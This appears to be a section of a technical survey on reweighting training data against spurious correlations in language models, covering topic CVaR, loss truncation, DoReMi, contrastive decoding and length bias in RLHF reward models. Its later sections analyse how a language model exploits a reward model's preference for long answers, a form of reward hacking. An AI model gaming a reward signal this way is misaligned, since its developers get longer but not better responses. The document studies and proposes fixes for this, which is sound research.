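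A weight can apply to a single token ($w_{d,t}$), to a document ($w_d$), or to a whole topic if all its documents have the same $w_d$. Choosing the weights is harder than in classification, where each example has one right label and a model's errors show which examples a shortcut cannot solve.

### Many correct continuations

A model that gives the right label a probability of 0.1 is making a mistake in NLI, but in free text 0.1 may be the best possible prediction for the word that comes next. "The film was" can continue with "long", "wonderful" or "shot in Prague", and the training text contains just one of these. A weak language model will therefore fail to predict many tokens for reasons unrelated to any shortcut, so its errors don't reliably identify minority examples.

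Next-token prediction also has no obvious target for balancing. It makes sense to give the three labels equal weight among SNLI examples that contain "nobody", but not to make every word in the vocabulary equally likely after "nobody". We need another target distribution to decide which continuations are too common.

Weighting whole documents is also imprecise. A biography of 1,000 tokens contains 1,000 predictions, and a shortcut may affect only the one that names the birthplace. Raising the document's weight also raises the weight of its punctuation, grammar and other facts.

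### Shortcuts in generated facts

Factual questions are the part of text generation closest to classification, since they usually have one right answer. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used them to study how spurious correlations lead language models to state false facts. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, university, employer and three other attributes, and trained small GPT-2-style models on descriptions of half of them. Each surname had an assigned value for an attribute. A person received their surname's value with probability $\rho$ and a random value otherwise.

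The researchers then asked the models about fictional people, created by changing the middle names of people in the training data. The higher $\rho$ was, the more often the models answered with the value assigned to the surname. Methods for detecting invented answers also performed worse. These methods rely on signs of uncertainty in the model's probabilities or internal vectors, but a model that relies on a strong correlation is confident even when it has no information about the person.

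Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unknown people also worked less well at high $\rho$. The models refused fewer questions about unknown people, and they answered fewer questions about known people correctly, mostly because they refused too many of them. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

The minority examples are the people whose attributes don't match their surnames. The models rarely gave a false answer about anyone in the training data, so they had probably memorized most of these exceptions and relied on the surname only when they had no other information. Reweighting can't add facts about people who aren't in the data. At best, it could make the surname less informative, which would make the models' guesses less confident and easier to detect. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

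They did look for the same pattern in four existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. To approximate the correlations in the training data, they measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer occur in the same Wikipedia articles. When this overlap was higher, the models reported more confidence and gave the same answer more consistently across ten attempts. On two open models, most detection methods were barely better than chance for the questions with the highest overlap.

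In one case, a model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, and it answered "Association for Computing Machinery" instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap with "computer scientist" was 0.0785 for the wrong answer and 0.0099 for the right one. This suggests that the model based its answer on her profession. However, her name also overlapped more with the wrong society (0.0006 vs. 0.0002), so her profession may not be the whole explanation. Unlike the experiment with surnames, these comparisons can't show that the correlation caused the error.

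### The worst-case mixture of topics

The earliest reweighting method for text generation discussed here, from *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019), protects rare topics. The paper starts from an experiment in which a language model trained only on Yelp restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 32 words. When reviews made up 10% of the training data and news the other 90%, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

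The training objective favors common topics because they contribute most to the average loss. A simple response is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which minimizes the average loss on the fraction $\alpha$ of sentences with the highest loss. This works very badly for text because those sentences include ungrammatical ones that no real test would contain. With $\alpha = 0.2$, perplexity on reviews rose above 80.

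Oren and colleagues therefore looked for the worst mixture of topics instead of the worst sentences. They used a standard topic model to sort the sentences into ten topics. If $p_{\text{train}}(z)$ is the share of topic $z$ in the training data, the worst-case mixture may raise that share by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{p} \sum_z p(z)\,\big(L_z(\theta) - H_z\big), \qquad p(z) \le \frac{p_{\text{train}}(z)}{\alpha}$$

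$L_z$ is the model's average loss on the topic, and $H_z$ is an estimate of how unpredictable the topic is in itself. Without $H_z$, the method would concentrate on the topics that are hardest to predict, even if the model couldn't do any better on them. The estimate comes from a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone. The bigram model's loss is higher than the best achievable loss, but this doesn't matter if the difference is about the same for every topic.

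During training, the method keeps a running average of $L_z - H_z$ for each topic. It gives each topic its maximum share, starting with the worst, until the shares add up to one. The table shows an invented example with $\alpha = 0.5$, so no share can more than double. The weight of a sentence is its topic's new share divided by its old share.

| Topic | Training share | $L_z - H_z$ | Worst-case share | Sentence weight |
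|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Sport | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Politics | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Finance | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The model then takes a training step with these weights, and the averages change. To keep training stable, Oren and colleagues never let a weight fall below 0.1 and never set $\alpha$ below 0.2.

When the training data was 10% reviews and 90% news, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with plain training, reversing about half of the increase caused by adding news. It also lowered perplexity on hotel reviews by 4 points, although the training data contained none. Without $H_z$, training focused almost entirely on news, which is less predictable than reviews. The choice of $\alpha$ mattered less, since a poor choice raised perplexity by two to three points.

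These results show better predictions on a neglected topic, but not weaker reliance on a shortcut. All sentences in a topic get the same weight, so correlations within the topic don't change. If surnames predict birthplaces equally well in every topic, no mixture of topics can weaken the link. Even within the reviews, topic CVaR did better on typical sentences about food and service, but plain training did better on some sentences about accidents and addresses.

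The conflict between topics may also be smaller for current models. Oren and colleagues trained on separate sentences, so their model had to predict the first words of each sentence without any context showing whether it came from a review or a news report. A model given a page of a review can use that page to predict what kind of text comes next.

### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

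As in classification, a high loss can mark a neglected pattern or an error, but in text it can also mark a passage that is simply unpredictable. Topic CVaR tries to correct for unpredictability but has no separate way to recognize errors. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) proposes nearly the opposite rule, which removes the highest-loss examples from training.

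Their main task was writing headlines for news stories. They checked 300 headlines from the training data by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model receives. One headline, for instance, says Microsoft is releasing an upgrade on Thursday, but the accompanying text doesn't mention the day. A model can only reduce its loss on such headlines by learning to guess days, and it will then invent them for other stories. Headlines with facts missing from the text had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. More than 80% of headlines with a loss above 40 contained such facts.

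Loss truncation first trains the model normally on all the data, because early losses are a poor guide to which examples are bad. It then tracks the losses on recent examples and skips any example whose loss is in the top fraction $c$. Kang and Hashimoto set $c$ to 0.6 for headlines, which dropped more than half of the data at this stage. If 35% of all headlines contain facts that are not in their text, at least 25 of every 60 dropped headlines must have been faithful.

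They justify the method with a bound on $D$, which measures how easily the best possible classifier could tell the model's text from human text. It ranges from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always right):

$$D^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat p) + 2c + c^2$$

The KL term measures how far the model $\hat p$ is from the remaining data $p_t$. The bound explains why dropping a few bad examples can help, since a single example to which the model assigns zero probability makes the ordinary loss infinite but barely changes $D$. At $c = 0.6$, however, the last two terms add up to 1.56. $D$ can't exceed 1, so the bound tells us nothing new about $D$ in the main experiment.

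The method still helped in practice. On scales from 0 to 1, the quality score based on human ratings rose from 0.58 to 0.70, and diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.88. For factual accuracy, Kang and Hashimoto added a selection step that generates many headlines and picks one from the 10% with the lowest loss. The average accuracy rating was then 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 3.51 for beam search, a standard way to find likely text. But diversity fell to 0.12. They did not report factual accuracy for truncation without the selection step, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the training method.

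Truncation is risky when the goal is to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. Examples that contradict the shortcut also have high loss, so truncation would tend to remove the examples that adaptive reweighting upweights.

### Excess loss over a reference model

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used a second model to judge whether a high loss can be reduced. Their method chooses how much text to take from each domain, such as Wikipedia, GitHub or web pages. It first trains a small reference model on the original mixture. It then trains a proxy model of the same size with Group DRO, which raises the weight of the worst groups. The groups are the domains, and the measure for each domain is the excess loss:

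$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \max\big(\ell_j^{\text{proxy}} - \ell_j^{\text{ref}},\, 0\big)$$

The sum covers the $N_i$ tokens from domain $i$ in the current batch. If the reference model predicts a token well and the proxy doesn't, the proxy can still learn to predict it better. If neither predicts it well, the token is probably unpredictable and adds little to the excess loss. DoReMi averages the domain weights over the proxy's training and uses them as sampling proportions for a larger model.

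Xie and colleagues tested this on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains. They used models with 280 million parameters to choose the domain weights, then used those weights to train a model with 8 billion. The large model had lower perplexity than the baseline in all 22 domains, and its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher. It reached the baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps. Finding the weights took 8% of the computation needed to train the large model.

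In the new mixture, the share of general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while that of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The model still got better at predicting arXiv papers, perhaps because more of what it learned from the varied web text carried over to them. But a proxy with a billion parameters produced different weights, with the most on another collection of web text, and the resulting 8-billion-parameter model improved less.

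Choosing domains only by the proxy's loss, which favors hard text, or only by the reference model's loss, which favors easy text, gave smaller gains than using both in the excess loss. How the weights were used in training also seemed to matter. The proxy applies changing weights to its loss, while the main model trains normally on text sampled in the final proportions. The table shows the average loss per token across the domains.

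| Parameters | Plain training | Proxy with weighted loss | Main model on resampled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.32 | 2.27 | 2.13 |
| 1 billion | 1.87 | 2.02 | 1.83 |

The larger proxy did worse than a model given plain training, though its weights still improved the main model. Xie and colleagues suspect that resampling works better than weighting the loss. The comparison doesn't test this on its own, because the proxy's weights also kept changing during training.

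An invented example with three documents of equal length shows how the rules differ. One is a contract in a format the model has rarely seen, one is a list of random serial numbers, and one repeats a false claim that many websites have copied. Each document's loss is an average per token, and truncation drops documents with a loss above 3.5. The last two columns show the weights after one exponential update from equal weights, using loss in the first column and excess loss in the second.

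| Document | Current loss | Reference loss | Excess loss | Truncation | Weight by loss | Weight by excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | drop | 0.30 | 0.445 |
| Serial numbers | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.1 | drop | 0.37 | 0.110 |
| Copied false claim | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | drop | 0.33 | 0.445 |

Truncation removes the useless serial numbers and the false claim, but also the useful contract. Weighting by loss favors the serial numbers, from which the model can't learn anything general. Weighting by excess loss avoids this, but it treats the false claim like the contract because both are learnable. It gives some protection against one-off errors, such as the unsupported "Thursday" in the headline, since the reference model can't predict those either. It can't filter out errors that follow a pattern, such as those produced by a shortcut.

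### Later work on data mixtures

Later results with DoReMi were mixed. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared existing methods for choosing data mixtures against stratified sampling, which fixes each group's share in advance. No existing method consistently beat stratified sampling on average perplexity, and some results were up to 6.9 points worse. The paper's own method beat stratified sampling on all six datasets, but by an average of only 0.27 points.

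*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) includes two versions of DoReMi, labeled "proportional" and "uniform", presumably after their starting mixtures. At the largest training budget, the proportional version had a loss of 1.47 on mathematics problems and the uniform version 2.42, compared with 1.18 for the mixture used for OLMo, an open language model. If the labels do refer to the starting mixtures, DoReMi depends heavily on the choice of starting mixture, which it was supposed to make less important.

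Other methods use different units or targets. *SampleMix* (2025) weights individual documents by quality and diversity. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) weights large groups of text to reduce validation loss, then measures accuracy on other tasks. It also describes the selection of single tokens as a separate line of research. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) clusters text and tunes the cluster weights on three question-answering and common-sense datasets.

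*CausalMix* (2026) treats choosing a data mixture as a causal inference problem. Its baselines include two earlier methods, one that trains many small models to predict which mixture will perform best and another that adjusts the mixture during training.

This work mainly measures loss and task accuracy, neither of which shows whether a model relies on a shortcut. Using a spurious cue lowers the loss wherever the cue holds, so a data mixture that strengthens the cue can look like an improvement. Detecting this would require test cases where the cue is misleading, as in HANS.

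*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) comes closer to measuring shortcuts. It fine-tunes BERT-type models to fill in missing words, giving more weight to the groups of sentences the models handle worst, to reduce social stereotypes. In its example, "The doctor presented [BLANK] research at the conference", an unbiased model should give "his" and "her" the same probability. The paper reports less bias with little loss of performance. But the example works because it compares just two words and specifies the right balance between them, which makes it more like classification than open-ended writing.

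A language model can also set the weights. In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) trained one language model, the adversary, to assign more probability to examples on which another model does badly. An example's weight is its probability under the adversary divided by its probability under the adversary before this training. This method doesn't need a fixed list of topics, but they used it to train a classifier rather than a text generator.

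### Whether the weights keep their effect

Example weights can stop mattering once a network fits all its training data. This is less likely when a language model is trained on a large collection of text only once, because it can't predict every token. The following argument is based on the theory, and the studies above did not test it.

Suppose that "Ivanov was born in" is followed by "Moscow" in 90 biographies and by "Paris" in 10, and that nothing earlier in the text shows which city is right. The loss is lowest when the model gives Moscow a probability of 0.9. If each Paris biography counts nine times as much, the best probability is 0.5. In general, for a context $c$ and a next token $v$, the best prediction is

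$$p^*(v \mid c) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, c_i = c,\, v_i = v} w_i}{\sum_{i:\, c_i = c} w_i}$$

More training doesn't change this optimum, so the weights have a lasting effect. Xu and colleagues' result for data that no linear model can separate also supports this conclusion. DoReMi's gains are consistent with it but don't test it in isolation, because resampling also changes which texts the model is trained on.

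If the model reads the same biographies many times, however, and each contains a full name, it can memorize every birthplace. It then gives the right city a probability near 1 for all 100 people, so there is almost no error left for a larger weight on the Paris examples to correct. Its prediction for a new Ivanov may then depend little on the weights.

Wang and colleagues' experiment probably resembled this case. Their models were trained on 50 descriptions of each person in each of four passes, and they learned the exceptions but still relied on surnames for people who weren't in the training data. Extra weight on the exceptions might therefore have done little unless training had stopped earlier.

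Fine-tuning on a small dataset carries the same risk. The direct evidence comes from classifiers, such as those trained with Group DRO on MultiNLI. It plausibly extends to text generation, because models can easily memorize individual answers when the contexts are long and distinctive. Dropping examples, as loss truncation does, should again have a more lasting effect than reweighting them.

Large-scale pretraining can also repeat documents. DoReMi raised the share of philosophy papers in the Pile from 0.27% to 2.74%, so the model trained on about ten times as many tokens from them in the same number of steps. If a domain is small, an increase this large can repeat the same documents many times, and the argument from single-pass training no longer holds for those documents.

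### Dividing out a weaker model

In next-token prediction, a product of experts would have to combine the main model's probability $p$ and the bias-only model's probability $b$ for every token in the vocabulary instead of for a few labels. The two models would need the same vocabulary, and the bias-only model would have to run at every position. It would be harder to make the bias-only model learn the shortcut and little else. A small language model also learns spelling, grammar and common facts, and the main model would get little training signal for whatever the small one already predicts well.

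For example, some models split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and even a small model gives "orn" a probability of about 0.99 after "unic". If the main model starts with equal probabilities for all tokens, the product of the two models already gives "orn" 0.99. The gradient on the main model's score for "orn" is then only −0.01, compared with almost −1 in plain training. As a result, the main model may not be able to finish the word when it later runs alone.

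One solution would be to limit the bias-only model to positions where the shortcut matters. For the invented biographies, it could predict the birthplace from the surname and give every token the same probability at all other positions. The main model would then learn spelling and grammar normally. This requires knowing the shortcut and finding the tokens it affects, which is possible in a controlled experiment but much harder in ordinary text.

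Contrastive decoding avoids the training problem by using the weaker model only when generating text. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, trained neither model specially. They took a large language model and a small one from the same family, such as OPT with 13 billion and 125 million parameters, and scored each possible next token by

$$s(v) = \log p_{\text{large}}(v \mid c) - \log p_{\text{small}}(v \mid c)$$

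Dividing a large model's probabilities by those of a small model is closely related to the product of experts. If the product $p \cdot b$ matches the training data, the main model $p$ must be proportional to the data distribution divided by $b$. A normally trained large model approximates the data distribution, so dividing by the small model's probabilities gives approximately the same quotient.

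The quotient can be misleading for unlikely tokens. In one example, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and the small model gave it $8 \times 10^{-14}$. The ratio is almost 40,000, so this meaningless token got the highest score. Conversely, "orn" after "unic" scores close to zero because both models give it a probability near 1. Li and colleagues therefore consider only tokens that the large model rates at least a tenth as probable as its most likely token, which leaves only "orn" after "unic". A main model trained in a product of experts and then used alone has no such cutoff.

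The method made generated stories, news and encyclopedia articles more coherent. Human raters preferred its text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, which draws from the most likely tokens. The method's text had a somewhat less varied vocabulary, especially with the smaller of the large models. Replacing the small model with one that only counts short word sequences reduced quality, because its errors were too different from those of the large model.

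These tests measured writing quality, not reliance on a spurious correlation. Contrastive decoding could help with factual shortcuts if the small model relies on them more strongly than the large one. In the computer scientist example, suppose the large model gives the wrong society a probability of 0.60 and the right one 0.10, while the small model gives them 0.50 and 0.02. If each name is a single token, the ratios of the large model's probability to the small model's are 1.2 and 5, so the method chooses the right society. But if the large model gave the right society only 0.05, the method would exclude it for falling below the cutoff of 0.06.

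## Reward models that prefer long answers

An open-ended prompt rarely has one right answer, but people can say which of two responses they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, uses these judgments in two stages. First, a reward model learns from pairs of responses to score the preferred one higher. A language model then generates responses to new prompts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The first stage is a classification problem, so the earlier methods against shortcuts apply to it almost unchanged. The best-studied shortcut in reward models is response length.

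### Learning from pairs

Let $r(x, y)$ be the score that the reward model gives to response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that response $A$ beats response $B$ is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. If $y_i^+$ is the preferred response in pair $i$ and $y_i^-$ the rejected one, the loss is

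$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big)$$

Ordinary training sets every $w_i$ to 1, which gives the usual cross-entropy loss with two labels, "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". The minority examples for the length shortcut are the pairs in which people preferred the shorter response.

Such pairs are common. In open preference datasets, the longer response is preferred only 56–63% of the time, according to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). This correlation is far weaker than the one between "nobody" and contradiction in SNLI, but the second stage of RLHF can amplify it. Suppose that two responses are equally good and people choose the longer one 60% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the reward model scores the longer response higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.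 The language model learns to raise its score, limited only by a penalty for drifting away from its original behavior, so it can end up writing the longer response more than 60% of the time.

If the penalty has strength $\lambda$ and training reaches its optimum, a score lead of $d$ multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by $e^{d/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.04$, a value used in practice, a lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 25,000. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but even a slight preference for length in the reward model strongly pushes the language model toward longer responses.

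### How much of the improvement was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) measured this effect with 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions. Stack contains answers from a technical forum, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which the worse response came from a model prompted to be unhelpful.

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped responses into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores within each band before and after reinforcement learning. They also ran the second stage with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target. The table shows average response lengths in tokens, the share of the reward gain that remained within the bands, and how often language model judges preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

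| Dataset | Length before | Length after | Gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer responses. The gain on Stack may seem less dependent on length partly because its responses were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

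The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The judges may prefer long responses, but this can't fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight responses from the original WebGPT model, the average length was 141 tokens and the win rate was 48%. The model trained on the length reward won 56% of the time with 118 tokens. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting explains the difference, because a model that has to write more while staying close to normal text will add description instead of repeating itself. Training on the length reward without the penalty gave a win rate of 53%.

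Changes to the second stage did not solve the problem. A stronger drift penalty, rescaled rewards and a deduction for length often made responses shorter than standard training did, but they also lowered the reward, and responses were still longer than before RLHF. Training with the deduction for length failed on two of the three datasets. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward model was the main cause.

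### Adding a length score during training

A product of experts can target the reward model directly. Let $b(y)$ be a second score that depends only on the length of the response. Training uses the sum of the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\Delta r + \Delta b), \qquad \Delta r = r(x,A) - r(x,B), \quad \Delta b = b(A) - b(B)$$

Adding the scores has the same effect as multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling them, as in the product used for NLI.

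Suppose response $A$ has 150 words, response $B$ has 50, and the length score is 0.01 per word. The length scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so $\Delta b = 1$. If the main model scores the responses at 0.4 and 0.2, $\Delta r = 0.2$. The table shows the probability that $A$ wins and the size of the gradient on the score difference. The size of the gradient is 1 minus the probability that the response the person preferred wins.

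| | Main model alone | With the length score |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that $A$ wins | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Gradient if the person preferred $A$ | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Gradient if the person preferred $B$ | 0.55 | 0.77 |

A preference for the shorter response changes the main model 3.3 times as much as a preference for the longer one when the length score is included, but only 1.2 times as much when it isn't. After training, the main model scores responses without the length score, so $A$ loses the extra point it received for its length.

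In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) built a reward model on this principle, but they kept the bias-only model weak instead of giving it the length directly. It had 560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the main model, and a higher learning rate, since small models that learn quickly tend to pick up simple patterns. They also added random noise to its input, which obscures what the words mean but leaves their number unchanged. They trained the two models together and used only the main one to supply rewards for the language model.

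The design doesn't restrict the bias-only model to learning about length, so like the weak models used for NLI, it could also capture useful patterns. The published formula differs from the sum above. It takes logarithms of the two rewards, applies a softmax and feeds the difference between the results into the logistic function. A softmax gives values between 0 and 1, so the difference can't exceed 1 and the predicted probability can't exceed 0.73. Taken literally, the formula keeps the model from predicting any preference with high confidence, though the actual code may work differently.

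Shen and colleagues report that their reward model scored responses of different lengths more evenly and led to better language models. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found smaller benefits in a later comparison, reported in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They trained two language models with this kind of reward model and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Average accuracy was 0.3 points above the baseline for one model and 2.2 points above it for the other.

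*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model with two output heads that share the same internal features. During the reward model's training, the two heads' scores add up to the reward. One head learns to predict length, while a penalty discourages the other from correlating with it. Only the second head, which is meant to capture quality, supplies rewards for training the language model.

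*ODIN* compares the quality of responses at different lengths, since a method can otherwise appear better just by making responses longer. Its reward model gave a better trade-off between quality and length than alternatives such as clipping rewards and penalizing length, with two reinforcement learning algorithms. The researchers got the best results from these alternatives by tuning all the training settings together, but found no clear rule for choosing the settings.

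### When the longer answer is better

A longer answer is often better because it contains more useful information. Length thus resembles the necessary features in NLI, since shortening an answer can remove what made it good. The link between length and content also violates the independence assumption behind the product of experts.

Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the time in a set of pairs, always because it includes a step that the shorter one leaves out. A length score can fit these pairs by giving the longer response a lead of $\log 4 = 1.39$. The main model then gets no training signal to value the missing step. A model that rewards the step and ignores length would fit the pairs equally well, so we can't tell from the data which model is right. To tell them apart, we need either pairs in which length and content differ independently or an assumption about how they are related.

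Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the training data, but this made the reward models less accurate. They selected pairs so that the preferred response was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. On RLCD, accuracy fell by seven points and the correlation hardly changed. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect useful information that came with length, and some may be due to having less data. A form of data augmentation worked better, lowering the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy.

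Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, varied length without changing whether the answer was correct. For each school mathematics question, they used a language model to produce an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a much longer version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long.

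All five reward models failed this test. An older one chose the correct answer far more often when that answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

One of these newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still had a correlation of 0.267 between answer length and score on a general benchmark. Such a correlation can arise because good answers in the benchmark tend to be longer, or because some questions call for long answers that also score well. The correlation alone therefore doesn't measure length bias, and reducing it to zero isn't always the right goal.

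### Removing information about length

This makes the most cited figures for recent methods hard to interpret. In December 2025, Li and colleagues introduced a method that penalizes the mutual information between the reward model's internal features and the unwanted cue. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it also captures relationships that correlation misses.

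Computing it exactly is impractical, so they train a small classifier alongside the reward model. From the difference between the internal vectors for the two responses, the classifier predicts whether the preferred response is the longer one. If $h_i$ is this difference for pair $i$, $b_i$ the correct answer and $q$ the classifier's probability, the penalty for a batch of $B$ pairs is

$$L_{\text{debias}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid h_i)\Big]$$

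The first term is high when the classifier predicts the right answer for a pair, and the second is high when its prediction would fit the other pairs equally well. The difference is zero if the vectors contain no information about length. The reward model minimizes its ordinary loss plus a multiple of this penalty, while the classifier keeps learning to detect any length information that remains.

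The reward models were trained on about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset and tested on the RM-Bench benchmark. The correlation between length and score was 0.533 for a plain reward model and 0.468 with the new method, the lowest of all the methods compared. A straight-line relationship with length still accounted for 22% of the variation in scores, down from 28%. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, but the reduction is small for a method designed to remove information about length.

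The plain model prefers long responses even though the preferred responses in its training data were shorter on average, at 623 tokens including the prompt, compared with 707 for the rejected ones. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the pairwise loss itself makes models prone to learning a length rule. But a few very long rejected responses could produce these averages even if the longer response was preferred in most pairs, and the model's pretraining or the test data could also explain part of the correlation with length.

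The new reward model also led to better language models. Llama 3.1 8B trained with it averaged 66.2% accuracy on the nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. About three quarters of this gain came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge on which the baseline did unusually badly. Excluding TriviaQA, the gain was 0.9 points. A second model's average rose by 3.6 points, and the gain was spread more widely across the benchmarks. On open-ended questions, the trained Llama model won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline, and its responses were about 10% shorter.

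### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining is not always necessary. Fein and colleagues remove length from a finished reward model's last internal vector, just before the model computes the score. They average this vector over long correct answers and over short correct answers to the same questions, and scale the difference to get a direction $p$ of length 1. For each new response with vector $h$, they then subtract the part that lies along this direction:

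$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The correction narrowed the gap between short and long correct answers, both in models that favored length and in models that penalized it. It also worked beyond the mathematics questions used to find the direction. On the general benchmark RewardBench 2, the older model's correlation between length and score fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had penalized long correct answers, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. The five models' average accuracy there fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant loss, but their test allowed for a loss of up to five points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

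They also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 responses to each prompt, which is closer to how a language model would exploit a bias. On new mathematics questions, the average size of the correlation within a prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The small gain suggests that length bias was not the main reason these models picked wrong answers.

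SteerRM, another method from 2026, also changes a model after training. It finds internal features that respond to formatting, such as headings and lists, and suppresses them when the model scores a response. Its results are the main comparison for a method that reweights training examples.

### Weighting pairs by their estimated effect

The reweighting methods for classification give an example more weight if a weak model gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues instead estimate how each training pair affects the behavior they want to change. They call the method patterning, and *Patterning in Practice* is its first test outside small models and artificial tasks.

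Wang and colleagues define the unwanted behavior with RM-Bench. Each of its 1,327 prompts comes with a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the Easy comparisons, the incorrect response does in the Hard ones, and the styles match in the Normal ones. A reward model that ignores style should do equally well on all three. Their plain model, based on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 Skywork pairs, scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard.

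To find out which pairs cause this gap without retraining the model once per pair, they start from the trained model and take small training steps with random noise added. A penalty keeps the parameters close to their original values. This yields 400 slightly different versions of the model. They measure each version's loss on the training pairs and on the three parts of RM-Bench.

If versions with a lower loss on some pair also tend to have a lower loss on Hard, extra weight on that pair should help with Hard. The estimated effect, or susceptibility, is a covariance across the versions:

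$$\chi_{ij} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - \bar\ell\,\big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the loss on part $i$ of RM-Bench, $\ell_j$ is the loss on training pair $j$, and $\bar\ell$ is the average training loss. A negative $\chi_{ij}$ means that shifting weight to pair $j$ should lower the loss on part $i$.

The next step is to choose a target $d\mu$ for how the three losses should change. Wang and colleagues used $(2, -1, -2)$ for Easy, Normal and Hard, which asks the model to get worse where style helps and better where it misleads. The weight of pair $j$ is then

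$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\, \chi_j^{\top} (\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1} d\mu$$

The vector $\chi_j$ contains the pair's three estimated effects, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Pairs whose effects match the target get more weight. The matrix $(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}$ corrects for the many pairs that affect several parts of the benchmark at once.

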